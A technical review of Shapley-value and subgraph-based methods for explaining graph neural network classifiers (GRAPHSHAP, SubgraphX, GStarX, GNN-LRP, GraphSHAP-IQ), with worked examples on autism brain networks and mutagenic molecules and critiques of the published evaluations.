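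A shared edge can also give credit to a motif that the classifier never uses. If a classifier returns 1 when triangle A is complete and 0 otherwise, masking triangle B still changes the output because it removes the edge the two triangles share. Both triangles score ½, although nothing attached to node 4 affects the prediction.

In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) suggest the opposite rule for shared parts, where a node stays as long as at least one unmasked motif contains it. Applied to edges, this rule would keep 2–3 until both triangles were masked, so A would score 1 and B would score 0. But in every query, the rule also masks all nodes that belong to no motif, so it is better suited to a list of motifs that covers the whole graph than to ten small motifs in a brain network.

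Some classifiers avoid the problem because they take larger structures as input. Papillon and Miolane explain networks that store a separate vector for each atom, bond and ring. Their method can detach a ring and leave its bonds in place. An ordinary graph classifier has no separate vector for a ring, so the only way to mask one is to alter its atoms or bonds.

Adding up edge scores would handle the overlap worse. With independent edges, A's three edges add up to 0.5 and B's to 0.3, for a total of 0.8 instead of 0.6. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that sums over overlapping groups violate efficiency, and proposes rescaling them. GRAPHSHAP needs no rescaling because the motifs themselves are the players. *Shapley Sets* (2023) proposes a single joint score for features that interact, which would give the two triangles 0.6 together. This avoids an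 arbitrary split but doesn't show which triangle matters more.

### The depth-1 shortcut

Because the number of queries doubles with every motif, Perotti and colleagues approximate the scores from the two ends of the lattice. They define the depth of a subset as the number of masked or unmasked motifs, whichever is smaller. The depth-1 approximation keeps two differences per motif:

- the fall in the output from masking this motif alone in the original graph;
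- the fall from masking this motif last, after all the others.

Averaging the two puts the result on the same scale as the exact score. This takes 22 queries for ten motifs, compared with 1,024 for the exact calculation, and 202 queries for 100 motifs, compared with about 10³⁰.

The depth-1 average is exact for every motif when the classifier combines motifs at most in pairs. This follows from a result by Mayer and Wüthrich, who prove that averaging each player's contribution over an ordering of the players and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values if players interact at most in pairs. A motif placed first in an ordering comes last in its reverse, and these two positions supply the two depth-1 differences.

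It can fail completely when three motifs interact. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if at least two of the motifs A, B and C are present, and 0 otherwise. These are the differences for A:

| Motifs already masked | Output before masking A | Output after masking A | Difference | Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | ⅓ |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | ⅙ |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | ⅙ |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |

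The exact score is ⅙ + ⅙ = ⅓, and B and C also score ⅓. The depth-1 approximation uses only the first and last rows, so it gives all three motifs a score of 0.

Any rule with a threshold can cause this failure, such as Lanciano and colleagues' rule that more than 62 connected pairs among 15 brain regions indicate autism. Suppose a child has 80 such pairs, and a user divides them into eight motifs of ten edges. Masking one motif leaves 70 connected pairs, which is still above the threshold. If the other seven are already masked, only ten pairs are left, and masking them changes nothing. Each motif's depth-1 score is therefore 0, although its exact score is ⅛.

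Comparing the sum of the depth-1 scores with the drop in output from masking everything can reveal errors without extra computation. In both examples, the scores sum to 0, but masking everything lowers the output by 1. Even when the two match, individual scores may be wrong because errors can cancel.

Random orderings are an alternative for long lists. Papillon and Miolane use them for inputs with many parts, and Mayer and Wüthrich recommend pairing each ordering with its reverse. A pair of orderings takes about as many queries as the depth-1 approximation, and its scores always add up to the total masking effect. But the scores from a single pair can be badly wrong. In the two-of-three example, a pair gives the middle motif in the ordering a score of 1 and the other two 0. The scores approach ⅓ only after many random orderings.

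### Tests on artificial graphs

Perotti and colleagues first tested GRAPHSHAP on data in which they controlled the importance of each motif. They generated 500 random graphs, 250 per class, each with 100 nodes and 20% of all possible edges. They defined six ten-edge motifs and assigned each to a class. For each graph and motif, they intervened with a set probability, inserting the motif if its class matched the graph's and deleting it otherwise.

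The classifier had two graph transformer layers, which use attention to combine messages, followed by two ordinary layers. It was right for 79% of test graphs. The average scores followed the design:

| Motif | Class it indicates | Probability of insertion or deletion | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | None (control) | 0 | 0.0009 |
| M₁ | 1 | 0.15 | 0.0010 |
| M₂ | 0 | 0.30 | −0.0049 |
| M₃ | 1 | 0.45 | 0.0072 |
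| M₄ | 0 | 0.60 | −0.0108 |
| M₅ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.0263 |

From M₁ onwards, the signs of the averages match the classes, and their sizes increase with the probabilities. But M₁ barely differs from the control, so the averages are not enough to identify a motif that the generator inserted or deleted in only 15% of cases. These averages probably come from "remove" masking. Under "toggle", M₅ would tend to score below zero in graphs that lack it, because adding it raises the probability of class 1.

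To compare the masking rules, Perotti and colleagues gave every motif in every graph an expected score. The score is 0 if the generator neither inserted nor deleted the motif. Otherwise, its magnitude is the motif's insertion probability. For a motif that indicates class 1, the score is positive if the generator inserted the motif and negative if the generator deleted it. The signs are reversed for a motif that indicates class 0. GRAPHSHAP's scores increased with the expected scores under both rules, but the Spearman rank correlation was stronger under "Toggle", at 0.81.

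This definition favours "toggle". When the generator has deleted M₅ from a graph, the expected score is −0.75, but "remove" has no edges to delete and must return 0. The result is good evidence that "toggle" can detect the importance of an absent motif. It is weaker evidence that the scores are faithful to the classifier, because the expected scores come from the rules used to generate the data, and the classifier got 21% of test graphs wrong, so it did not follow those rules exactly.

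Perotti and colleagues ran GNNExplainer and SubgraphX on the same graphs and converted their outputs to motif scores, which neither method returns. For GNNExplainer, they averaged the edge weights within each motif. SubgraphX searches for one important subgraph and returns a set of nodes with all the edges between them, so they scored each motif by its Jaccard similarity to that subgraph, which is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union. Neither method distinguished the often-inserted motifs from the rarely inserted ones, and neither detected the importance of absent edges.

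The comparison shows that these outputs are hard to convert into motif scores, but it provides little evidence about which method explains a classifier best. Only GRAPHSHAP received the list of the six motifs the generator used. GNNExplainer also cannot report evidence against a prediction in a single run, so it could not produce half of the expected scores. A more informative baseline would mask each of the six motifs once and record the change in the output. It would use the same list and only seven queries per graph, and would show how much the Shapley average adds.

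*WOMBAT* (2026) compares explanation methods on molecules, using a benchmark that was not designed for GRAPHSHAP. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer did poorly even on simple patterns. Sampled Shapley values did reasonably well, but were still far from perfect on the more complex patterns. In one test, they ranked all the relevant atoms above the others in only 3 of 22 molecules. Drawing more samples helped, especially with larger motifs. Because these Shapley values are assigned to individual atoms, the benchmark supports the general approach of masking and averaging but provides no evidence for using motifs.

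### How well the shortcut did

To test the depth-1 approximation, Perotti and colleagues generated five larger datasets, each with 5,000 training graphs, 500 test graphs and eight motifs. In one dataset, the generator inserted the motifs independently. In the other four, it tended to insert, or always inserted, two or three of them together. They computed exact scores from all 256 subsets of the motifs. The Pearson correlation between the exact and approximate scores was above 0.95 in all five datasets.

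These experiments vary how often motifs occur together in the data, which is different from how the classifier combines them. If the classifier adds the effects of two motifs, the shortcut is exact even when they always occur together. The shortcut fails for the two-of-three classifier even if its motifs occur independently. None of the five datasets had labels that depended on this kind of threshold.

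The masked motifs were also small compared with the graphs. A graph in these datasets has about 990 edges among 4,950 pairs of nodes, and masking one ten-edge motif changes at most ten pairs. In the earlier experiment, even the strongest motif had an average score below 0.03. Most smooth functions are nearly linear over such small changes, and the depth-1 average is exact for linear functions. The high correlations should therefore also hold for other classifiers with small, smooth responses, but they may not hold for classifiers whose output changes abruptly.

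Pearson correlation ignores scale, so approximate scores that are all five times too small would still correlate perfectly with the exact ones. With only eight motifs per graph, one large score can also produce a high correlation even if the other seven are in the wrong order.

### Brain networks of autistic people

Perotti and colleagues then applied GRAPHSHAP to their ABIDE brain networks of 871 autistic and typically developed people. They preprocessed the scans with code from two earlier projects. One was GAT-LI, a brain network classifier that Hu, Cao and colleagues (2021) explained with GNNExplainer.

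In GAT-LI, each region's features are its correlations with all 110 regions, so the classifier could still get a connection's strength from the features if masking deleted its edge. Perotti and colleagues' architecture can use the identity matrix as features instead. That matrix contains no information about connections, so deleting an edge removes the connection from the classifier's input.

Perotti and colleagues' classifier reached 68.5% test accuracy, which is typical for scans from many sites. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) gives 65–70% as the usual range. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on 1,035 people from ABIDE. A graph convolutional network reached 63.9%, logistic regression on the correlations 71.3%, and the best method 71.8%. The people and the brain atlas differ between these studies, so small gaps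 in accuracy mean little. When a classifier is wrong for almost a third of people, many of the explanations will be for wrong answers.

The explanations used ten motifs mined from the dataset, "toggle" masking and exact scores. (Their numbers are unrelated to those of the artificial motifs above.) Class 1 is autism, so a positive score supports that diagnosis. Perotti and colleagues discuss two autistic patients in detail:

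| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest score | About 0.02 | About 0.0004 |
| Main support for autism | M₅, which is absent | M₅, which is absent, among others |
| Main evidence against | None of note | M₂, which is absent |
| M₈ | Absent, positive score | Present, positive score |

M₈ appears to support autism both by its absence in P1 and by its presence in P2. M₈ could really be interacting with the rest of the brain network, but the masking rule offers a simpler explanation. Perotti and colleagues mark a motif as absent even if only one of its edges is missing from the graph. If M₈ had five edges and P1 had four of them, "toggle" would delete those four and add the fifth. Masking M₈ would then make almost the same change in both patients, so it would not be surprising for its score to have the same sign in both.

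The same doubt applies to M₅, whose absence is the main reason given for both diagnoses. A researcher could test this by running the classifier on the patient's graph twice, once with all of M₅'s edges and once with none. The difference between the two outputs is the effect of the complete motif, regardless of how many of its edges the patient has.

### From 10 motifs to 100

On the brain data, the depth-1 scores for the ten motifs had a median correlation of 0.997 with the exact scores, with quartiles of 0.994 and 0.999. Perotti and colleagues therefore used the shortcut to score 100 motifs, which they ranked by average absolute score across all the graphs. M₅ ranked first, and the averages fell steeply after the first few motifs.

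No one can compute exact scores for 100 motifs to check this ranking. The result for ten motifs supports it only partly, because a longer list allows more interactions and its motifs are more likely to share edges. Masking all 100 also changes much more of the graph, so the second depth-1 difference comes from a network that may look nothing like a brain network.

Overlap between motifs distorts the scores. Suppose the list contains four almost identical versions of a motif, and masking any one of them lowers the output by 0.04. Masking the others after the first changes almost nothing. The exact Shapley value gives each version 0.01. The depth-1 approximation gives each the average of 0.04 and 0, which is 0.02, so the four scores add up to 0.08, twice the real effect.

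Even exact scores are a poor basis for choosing among such motifs. Four versions of a motif that score 0.01 each would rank below an unrelated motif that scores 0.015, although the structure they share has a larger effect. Papillon and Miolane warn against using Shapley values to select players when one player can substitute for another. In their method for choosing parts of a network, they use the evaluations behind those values to narrow the options, then compare fully trained models. Merging near-copies of motifs before scoring would remove much of the problem.

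### What P2's tiny scores mean

Perotti and colleagues conclude from the scores of about 0.02 and 0.0004 that the classifier was more confident about P1 than about P2. The scores do not support this conclusion, because they measure how much the output changes, not how high it is. The paper does not give the predicted probability for either patient.

With the standard weights, P2's ten scores add up to the total effect of masking all ten motifs. None is much larger than 0.0004, so the total is at most about 0.004. Masking all ten would therefore barely change the classifier's output for P2, which might fall from 0.520 to 0.516, or from 0.995 to 0.991. One likely reason is that the list leaves out the connections the classifier used for P2.

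High confidence could also produce tiny scores. Classifiers usually compute a raw score and convert it into a probability with a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. For two classes, this raw score is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The same change in log-odds has very different effects on the probability:

| Original probability of autism | Fall in probability when the log-odds fall by 0.08 |
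|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.007 |
| 0.995 | 0.0004 |

If the classifier were undecided about P1 and almost certain about P2, a motif with the same effect on both patients' log-odds would therefore score 0.02 for P1 and 0.0004 for P2, which is the opposite of the published interpretation.

The size of a score also depends on the masking. Heidari and Rabusseau scored the atoms of small Mutagenicity molecules by replacing the features of masked atoms. The standard deviation of the classifier's raw score across the masked versions was 0.20 when they used the molecule's average features and 6.45 when they set every feature to 1. A large Shapley value can therefore come from a drastic replacement as well as from an important atom. The masking rule is the same for P1 and P2, but "toggle" may add many edges in one patient and delete many in the other.

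This also affects how to interpret M₂. Perotti and colleagues single it out because it mattered for P2 but was negligible on average across the dataset, and they suggest that such cases deserve further analysis. But M₂ was important only relative to P2's other scores, which were all tiny. A motif with an effect of a few ten-thousandths on one patient is unlikely to stand out in an average over 871 people.

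In P1's explanation, M₅ is the most important of the ten motifs, but its score of 0.02 does not show that it determined the diagnosis. If the classifier gave P1 a 0.80 probability of autism and masking all ten motifs lowered it to 0.77, the prediction would still be autism.

GRAPHSHAP already records the probability for the original graph and the probability with all motifs masked, which together would resolve much of this uncertainty. The first is the classifier's confidence, and the difference between them shows how much of the prediction the motif list can account for. Recomputing the scores in log-odds also requires no new queries, and would show whether P2's scores are small only because the probability is close to 1. If they stay small, the next step is to try other motifs on P2's graph. Finding one with a much larger effect would confirm that the original list missed something the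 classifier uses.

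## Searching for important subgraphs and measuring interactions

When a motif list leaves out the structure a classifier uses, every score on the list can be small, which may have happened with patient P2. Several methods avoid this problem because they don't use a list. Some search the input graph for an important subgraph, and others measure which nodes or edges jointly affect the prediction.

### A tree search over node removals

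EiG-Search ranks single edges before it builds a subgraph, so it does badly when two edges can replace each other. SubgraphX, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, introduced, scores whole subgraphs instead. It looks for the highest-scoring connected subgraph within a size limit. Even a molecule of 25 atoms can have too many connected subgraphs to score them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure best known from programs that play Go:

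1. Start with the whole graph. Consider removing each of up to 12 nodes, usually those with the fewest neighbours. If a removal splits the graph, keep only the largest piece.
2. Score each resulting subgraph, and move to the one that the selection rule below favours.
3. Repeat until the subgraph is within the size limit.
4. Credit the score of this final subgraph to every removal that led to it, and start again from the whole graph.
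5. After 20 rounds, return the final subgraph with the highest score.

The selection rule picks the removal a with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+\lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1+C(a)}$$

Here R(a) is the score of the subgraph left after removal a, C(a) is the number of times the search has chosen a, and Q(a) is the average score of the final subgraphs it reached after choosing a. The sum covers all the removals available at that point. The second term shrinks as C(a) grows, so early rounds try a variety of removals and later rounds favour those that led to high scores. λ controls the balance between these two behaviours.

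The score is a Shapley value in which the whole subgraph is one player and every nearby node is another. Running the classifier on the subgraph alone would be simpler, but can miss the subgraph's role in a larger pattern. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a molecule contains a nitro group attached to a carbon, and 0 otherwise. The nitro group alone gets 0. Adding it to a set of atoms raises the output by 1 if the set includes the carbon. The carbon joins before the nitro group in half of all joining orders, so the nitro group's Shapley value is ½.

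In a network with L layers, messages travel at most L steps, so SubgraphX treats only nodes within L steps of the subgraph as players. It draws 100 random sets of these players and averages the change in the output when the subgraph joins each set. To mask a node, it sets the node's features to zero but keeps its edges, because graph classifiers are sensitive to structural changes. Nodes more than L steps away stay masked throughout.

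Each score therefore takes 200 queries, and each step of the search takes up to 2,400. Cutting a 25-node graph to five nodes can take 20 steps per round, or 960,000 queries over 20 rounds if the program reuses no scores.

Yuan and colleagues measured the time on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms, taken from BBBP, a dataset that records whether compounds pass from the blood into the brain. Fidelity here means Fidelity⁺, the effect of removing the explanation.

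| Method | Seconds per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| The same search with every node as a player | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 seconds of training | 0.18 |

SubgraphX's fidelity was about three times that of the two edge methods. Yuan and colleagues credit the restricted range with making the search 11 times faster, but the version without the restriction also drew 1,000 random sets per score instead of 100. That difference could account for most of the speedup.

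The order of removals also affects speed and fidelity. In a separate test, removing the best-connected nodes first reduced the time from 107 to 22 seconds and fidelity from 0.66 to 0.61.

SubgraphX had the highest fidelity in five of six experiments and fell slightly behind PGExplainer in the other, a node-classification task. The example pictures are less convincing. In two mutagenic molecules from MUTAG, SubgraphX highlighted carbon rings. Yuan and colleagues count this as a success, but Luo and colleagues had observed that carbon rings are common in both classes.

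### Why the subgraph may not recur

SubgraphX searches each graph separately and doesn't compare the results, so it can return different subgraphs for two molecules even if the classifier applies the same rule to both.

The size limit makes the search likely to return different subgraphs for the same motif. The search stops as soon as the subgraph is small enough, so the result usually has exactly the permitted number of nodes. Suppose the limit is five atoms and the classifier responds only to nitro groups, which have three. The search then has to include two connected atoms that make no difference. These may be two carbons in one molecule, and a carbon and a sulfur in another. A person can see the shared nitro group, but a program that looks for exact repeats would treat the results as two different patterns.

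Requiring the subgraph to be connected causes another problem. In p-dinitrobenzene, four ring carbons separate the two nitro groups, so a connected subgraph needs ten atoms to include both. If the size limit is below ten atoms, SubgraphX can report only one of the groups. To describe a whole class, a researcher would have to collect the subgraphs from many molecules and work out what they share.

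### Sharing credit between neighbours

A plain Shapley value weights each group of players only by its size, whether or not edges connect its members. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *GStarX* that this is wrong for graphs. Their example is a positive sentence containing the words "good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". In its graph, words are nodes and grammatical relations are edges, and "not" connects to "good" only through "bad". A Shapley calculation still tests "not" and "good" without "bad", a combination that reverses the meaning.

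Suppose "good" normally raises the positive score by 0.4 but lowers it by 0.4 when only "not" is present. The Hamiache–Navarro value, the alternative that Zhang and colleagues adopt, uses different weights:

| Words already present | Change when "good" joins | Shapley weight | Hamiache–Navarro weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | ⅓ | ½ |
| "bad" | 0.4 | ⅙ | ¼ |
| "not" | −0.4 | ⅙ | 0 |
| "bad" and "not" | 0.4 | ⅓ | ¼ |

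The Shapley value of "good" is about 0.27, and its Hamiache–Navarro value is 0.4. In the actual sentence, GStarX gave "good" a normalised score of 0.115, compared with 0.037 from GraphSVX, a method based on Shapley values.

The Hamiache–Navarro weights come from repeatedly sharing credit between neighbours. If v(S) is the value of a connected group S, one round replaces it with

$$v^*(S)=v(S)+\tau\sum_{j}\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)-v(\{j\})\bigr)$$

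where the sum runs over the nodes next to S. The bracket is the surplus that S and its neighbour j produce by working together, and τ is the fraction that S receives in each round. The value of a disconnected group is the sum of the values of its connected pieces. The rounds continue until the values settle, and each node's final value is its score.

Players A and B from the background section earn 10 and 20 alone and 50 together. If an edge joins them and τ is 0.1, the surplus of 20 raises their values to 12 and 22 after one round. The remaining surplus of 16 raises them to 13.6 and 23.6 in the next round, and the values eventually converge to 20 and 30, their Shapley values. If no edge joins A and B, their values stay at 10 and 20, and the explanation omits the surplus.

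That is reasonable only if the classifier does not combine separate pieces of a graph. No message can pass between two disconnected words, but pooling and the final function can still make the effect of one depend on the other. Such interactions are possible in Zhang and colleagues' text classifiers because they use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each position of the node vectors. Discarding the interactions makes the scores easier to read, but they no longer fully describe the classifier.

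For graphs with more than ten nodes, GStarX samples as many random subgraphs as the graph has nodes and averages the scores from them. Each subgraph has fewer than ten nodes, so the scores cannot reflect a pattern that needs ten or more nodes.

Zhang and colleagues compared six methods on six datasets with a measure that combines Fidelity⁺ and Fidelity⁻ and adjusts for the explanation's size. It equals 0.5 when neither removing the explanation nor keeping only the explanation changes the prediction. GStarX was best on four datasets and averaged 0.573, against 0.557 for SubgraphX, which was best on the other two. The largest lead was on MUTAG, 0.617 to 0.525, but the test set there had only 20 molecules. Each score is the best of eight explanation sizes, which inflates the scores of all the methods. On BBBP molecules, GStarX took 31 seconds per graph and SubgraphX took 76.

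One MUTAG molecule suggests why scoring nodes can be useful. GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups. Keeping only these atoms raised the probability of the predicted class by 0.234 above its value for the whole molecule, while keeping the complete nitro groups raised it by 0.143. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network needs only the oxygens. This is plausible for that molecule, though a graph of unattached oxygen atoms is far from anything in the training data. SubgraphX could not have returned this explanation because the atoms are not connected.

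### Following walks through the layers

Node scores do not show how information travelled. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduces GNN-LRP, which divides the prediction among walks rather than nodes. A walk starts at an input node and, at each layer, either follows an edge or stays where it is. In a two-layer network, the walk 1→3→4 represents information moving from node 1 to node 3 in the first layer and on to node 4 in the second.

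The triangle with a tail from the background section has 38 such walks. Its two-layer network starts every node at a value of 1 and only adds values, so each walk contributes 1 and the pooled value is 38.

The relevance of a subgraph is the summed relevance of all walks that stay inside it. In the triangle, each of a walk's three positions can be node 1, 2 or 3, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 walks. The other 11 visit node 4. Deleting node 4 lowers the pooled value from 38 to 27, so the sum over walks is correct.

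Adding up the scores of the nodes in a subgraph can include walks that leave it. Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and each node gets credit for the walks that start there. The nodes then score 10, 10 and 12. The total of 32 includes five walks that start in the triangle and visit node 4, which is outside it.

In a trained network, walks carry different amounts. GNN-LRP finds these amounts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 6 that received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another passes back 4 and 2. For a graph convolutional network, the rule is

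$$R_{jKL\dots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\,R_{kL\dots}$$

Capital letters denote nodes, and small letters denote neurons within them. The number $\lambda_{JK}$ is the strength of the edge between J and K, and $h_j$ is the output of neuron j. The adjusted weight $w^{\wedge}_{jk}$ equals $w_{jk}+\gamma\max(0,w_{jk})$. A larger γ gives positive weights more influence and makes the result less noisy.

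The method needs the network's weights and internal values, as well as a rule for each type of layer. In a nonlinear network, a subgraph's relevance only estimates its effect, because deleting the rest of the graph can change which neurons are active.

To test the estimates, Schnake and colleagues added or removed nodes in the order given by each explanation and tracked the network's output. GNN-LRP had the best score, or tied with a simpler version of itself, in 13 of 14 comparisons across seven networks. GNNExplainer scored best in the other, on sentiment analysis. Some margins were small, such as 3.92 to 3.81 on an artificial dataset. Schnake and colleagues ranked subgraphs with GNNExplainer by adding up its edge weights. This is unreliable when edges act jointly, so the test favours methods that score joint effects.

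### Finding the strongest walks

The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. In the triangle with a tail, one to four layers give 12, 38, 120 and 380 walks, roughly tripling with each added layer. With M nodes and L layers, there can be up to $M^{L+1}$ walks.

Xiong and colleagues showed in 2022 that a program can add up a subgraph's relevance layer by layer, without listing every walk, as *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* explains. In the triangle, this means running the network on three nodes. Each node's value goes from 1 to 3 to 9, and the three final values add up to 27.

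A similar calculation, called max-product search, finds the single strongest walk by keeping the largest product at each step instead of the sum. Suppose a walk at node A can continue to B with a factor of 0.6 or to C with a factor of 0.4. The best continuation from B has a product of 0.5, and the best from C has a product of 0.9. Going through B gives 0.30 and going through C gives 0.36, so the program stores only "C, 0.36" for node A. It does this for every node, one layer at a time, and then reconstructs the best walk from the stored choices. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers.

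To find the next-best walk, the program divides the other walks into groups by where they first differ from the best one, and repeats the search in each group. Negative factors complicate this, because two of them multiply to a positive number. The program therefore ranks walks by absolute relevance, then discards those with negative relevance.

This search is exact only for walks through individual neurons. A walk through nodes combines many neuron paths, and the strongest path may not belong to the walk with the highest total. For example, one walk might contain a single path worth 0.5, while another contains four paths worth 0.2 each, or 0.8 in total. For walks between nodes, the paper uses an approximation that averages over neurons. The approximation is not guaranteed to be accurate, but it agreed well with exhaustive search on samples of ten graphs per dataset when γ was at least 0.2.

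The time savings are large. The second dataset below is a simulated epidemic, and a four-layer network predicts whether each person becomes infected.

| Walks found | BA-2Motifs | Epidemic among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.003 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| Strongest 25 | 0.12 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Strongest 1,000 | 2.6 seconds | 86 seconds |
| All | 15.9 seconds | More than 3,000 years (estimated) |

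In the epidemic, the five strongest walks included the true chain of infection 94% of the time. In the mutagenic molecule 1,4-naphthalenediamine, the ten strongest walks covered an amino group and the aromatic ring it is attached to, the combination known to be toxic.

### Measuring an interaction

Interactions measure joint effects directly. For nodes i and j, and a set T of other nodes that are present, the interaction is

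$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

Suppose a graph consists of a nitrogen and an oxygen, and a classifier gives these raw scores for toxicity:

| Nodes present | Raw score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Nitrogen | 0.5 |
| Oxygen | 0.7 |
| Both | 1.8 |

The interaction is 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.8. Nitrogen alone adds 0.3, oxygen alone adds 0.5, and having both adds another 0.8. The Shapley values are 0.7 and 0.9, because each atom receives half of the interaction. A negative interaction would mean that the atoms partly duplicate each other.

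Larger groups can interact too. The Möbius interaction of a group is the part of its effect that none of its smaller subgroups accounts for:

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

If a classifier returns 1 only when all three atoms of a nitro group are present, the group's Möbius interaction is 1 and all other interactions are 0. This identifies the nitro group as a unit without a motif list.

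### Exact interactions from limited reach

A graph with 30 nodes has about 1.07 billion subsets of nodes, so computing every interaction directly is infeasible. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* introduces GraphSHAP-IQ, which avoids most of this work. After ℓ layers, a node's vector depends only on nodes within ℓ steps. If pooling and the output layer are both linear, the classifier's raw score is a weighted sum of these vectors plus a constant. The interaction among a group of nodes is then exactly zero unless they all lie within ℓ steps of some single node.

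The program therefore queries the classifier only on subsets of these neighbourhoods:

$$\text{number of queries}\;\le\;\sum_i 2^{|N_i^{(\ell)}|}$$

where $N_i^{(\ell)}$ is the set of nodes within ℓ steps of node i, including i itself. In a ring of 30 atoms with two layers, each neighbourhood has five atoms, so the limit is 30 × 32 = 960 queries. For one real molecule of 30 atoms in the Mutagenicity dataset, the exact calculation took 7,693 queries.

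The saving disappears in dense graphs. In the brain networks of Perotti and colleagues, each region has about 11 neighbours on average, so two steps can reach most of the 110 regions. For such graphs, GraphSHAP-IQ has an approximate version that ignores interactions above a chosen size.

The exact version has several conditions:

- The pooling step must be linear, such as a sum or mean. Max pooling does not qualify.
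- The output layer must also be linear, with no further hidden layer.
- The scores explain the raw score before its conversion into a probability.
- Masking must not change nodes beyond the network's reach. GraphSHAP-IQ replaces a masked node's features with the graph's average and leaves the edges in place.

Converting raw scores to probabilities creates interactions that the raw scores don't have. Suppose two nitro groups are too far apart to share a neighbourhood, and each adds 2 to a raw score that starts at −1. The score is 1 with one group and 3 with both, so the interaction is 3 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = 0. The probabilities are 0.27 with neither group, 0.73 with one and 0.95 with both, so the interaction becomes 0.95 − 0.73 − 0.73 + 0.27 = −0.24. SubgraphX scores probabilities but includes only nearby nodes as players, so it can miss such interactions.

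A nonlinear readout has a similar effect. On Mutagenicity, a two-layer network with an extra hidden layer after pooling was about as accurate as one with a linear readout, but its interactions extended beyond the reach of message passing. The two networks had similar single-node and pairwise explanations, which highlighted nitro groups.

The masking also fails when all nodes have the same features, as in BA-2Motifs. The average then equals every node's own features, so masking changes nothing and all the scores are zero. A different baseline, such as the zeros that SubgraphX uses, avoids this.

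When GraphSHAP-IQ was applied to a network trained to detect benzene rings, the largest positive Möbius interaction in one 21-atom molecule belonged to exactly the six carbons of the ring. This is only one chosen example, but it is better evidence that the network uses the ring as a unit than a removal score would be, because a Möbius interaction subtracts the effects of single atoms and smaller groups.

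Exact results can still be too long to read, since a 30-atom molecule has 435 pairs of atoms and thousands of larger groups. Limiting the explanation to pairs shortens it, but the pair scores then include the effects of larger groups. For the classifier that needs all three atoms of a nitro group, the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair ⅓, while the older Shapley interaction index gives each pair ½. A reader who sees only the pair scores cannot tell that the classifier needs all three atoms.

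### Connected groups for and against

*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) combines pairwise interactions with the idea that only connected nodes should interact. Its Myerson–Taylor index replaces the classifier's output for a disconnected set of nodes with the sum of its outputs for the connected pieces, then computes a weighted average of each pair's interactions. The classifier therefore never has to run on a disconnected graph, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

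The replacement can badly misstate what the classifier does. If the classifier returns a probability of 0.9 for each of two separate nitro groups, the index assigns the pair the sum, 1.8, which is not a possible probability. Raw scores are safer because, with sum pooling and a linear output layer, the score for separate pieces together is already the sum of their individual scores, apart from a constant.

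Bui and colleagues' explainer, MAGE (a different method has the same name), uses the pairwise scores to search for several connected groups of nodes that do not overlap, with a limit on the total number of nodes. It maximises the total absolute score, so a group can count either for or against the prediction. In one test, they inserted a five-node cycle into a graph that the classifier had correctly labelled as containing a grid. MAGE identified the grid as evidence for the label and the cycle as evidence against it.

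The method was compared with SubgraphX and GStarX, among others. F1 measures how well the selected nodes match the expected motif, where 1 is perfect. Adjusted mutual information measures how well a method separates several motifs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

| Data | Measure | SubgraphX | GStarX | Myerson–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | F1 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
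| Mutagenic molecules | Adjusted mutual information | 0.60 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Molecules with benzene rings | Adjusted mutual information | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Sentences | Fidelity | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Sentences | Queries per graph | 255,000 | 17,000 | 2,000 |

For the first three rows, all the methods received the correct number of nodes in advance, which nobody would know in practice. The expected answers come from chemists and from the way the artificial graphs were built, not from the classifier. If a network relies only on oxygen atoms, a method that reports this will score poorly because the expected answer is the complete nitro group.

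A narrower test better supports taking connections into account. When Bui and colleagues replaced the Myerson–Taylor index with the Shapley–Taylor index and changed nothing else, F1 on BA-2Motifs fell from 0.86 to 0.71, but dropping the requirement that each group be connected barely changed the result. They acknowledge that their index lets all nodes in a connected piece cooperate freely, even when they are too far apart for messages to travel between them.

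### Choosing between the outputs

| Method | What it returns | What it needs from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | One connected subgraph | Queries and the number of layers |
| GStarX | One score per node | Queries |
| GNN-LRP and relevant walk search | Walks with a relevance for each | Weights, internal values and a rule for each type of layer |
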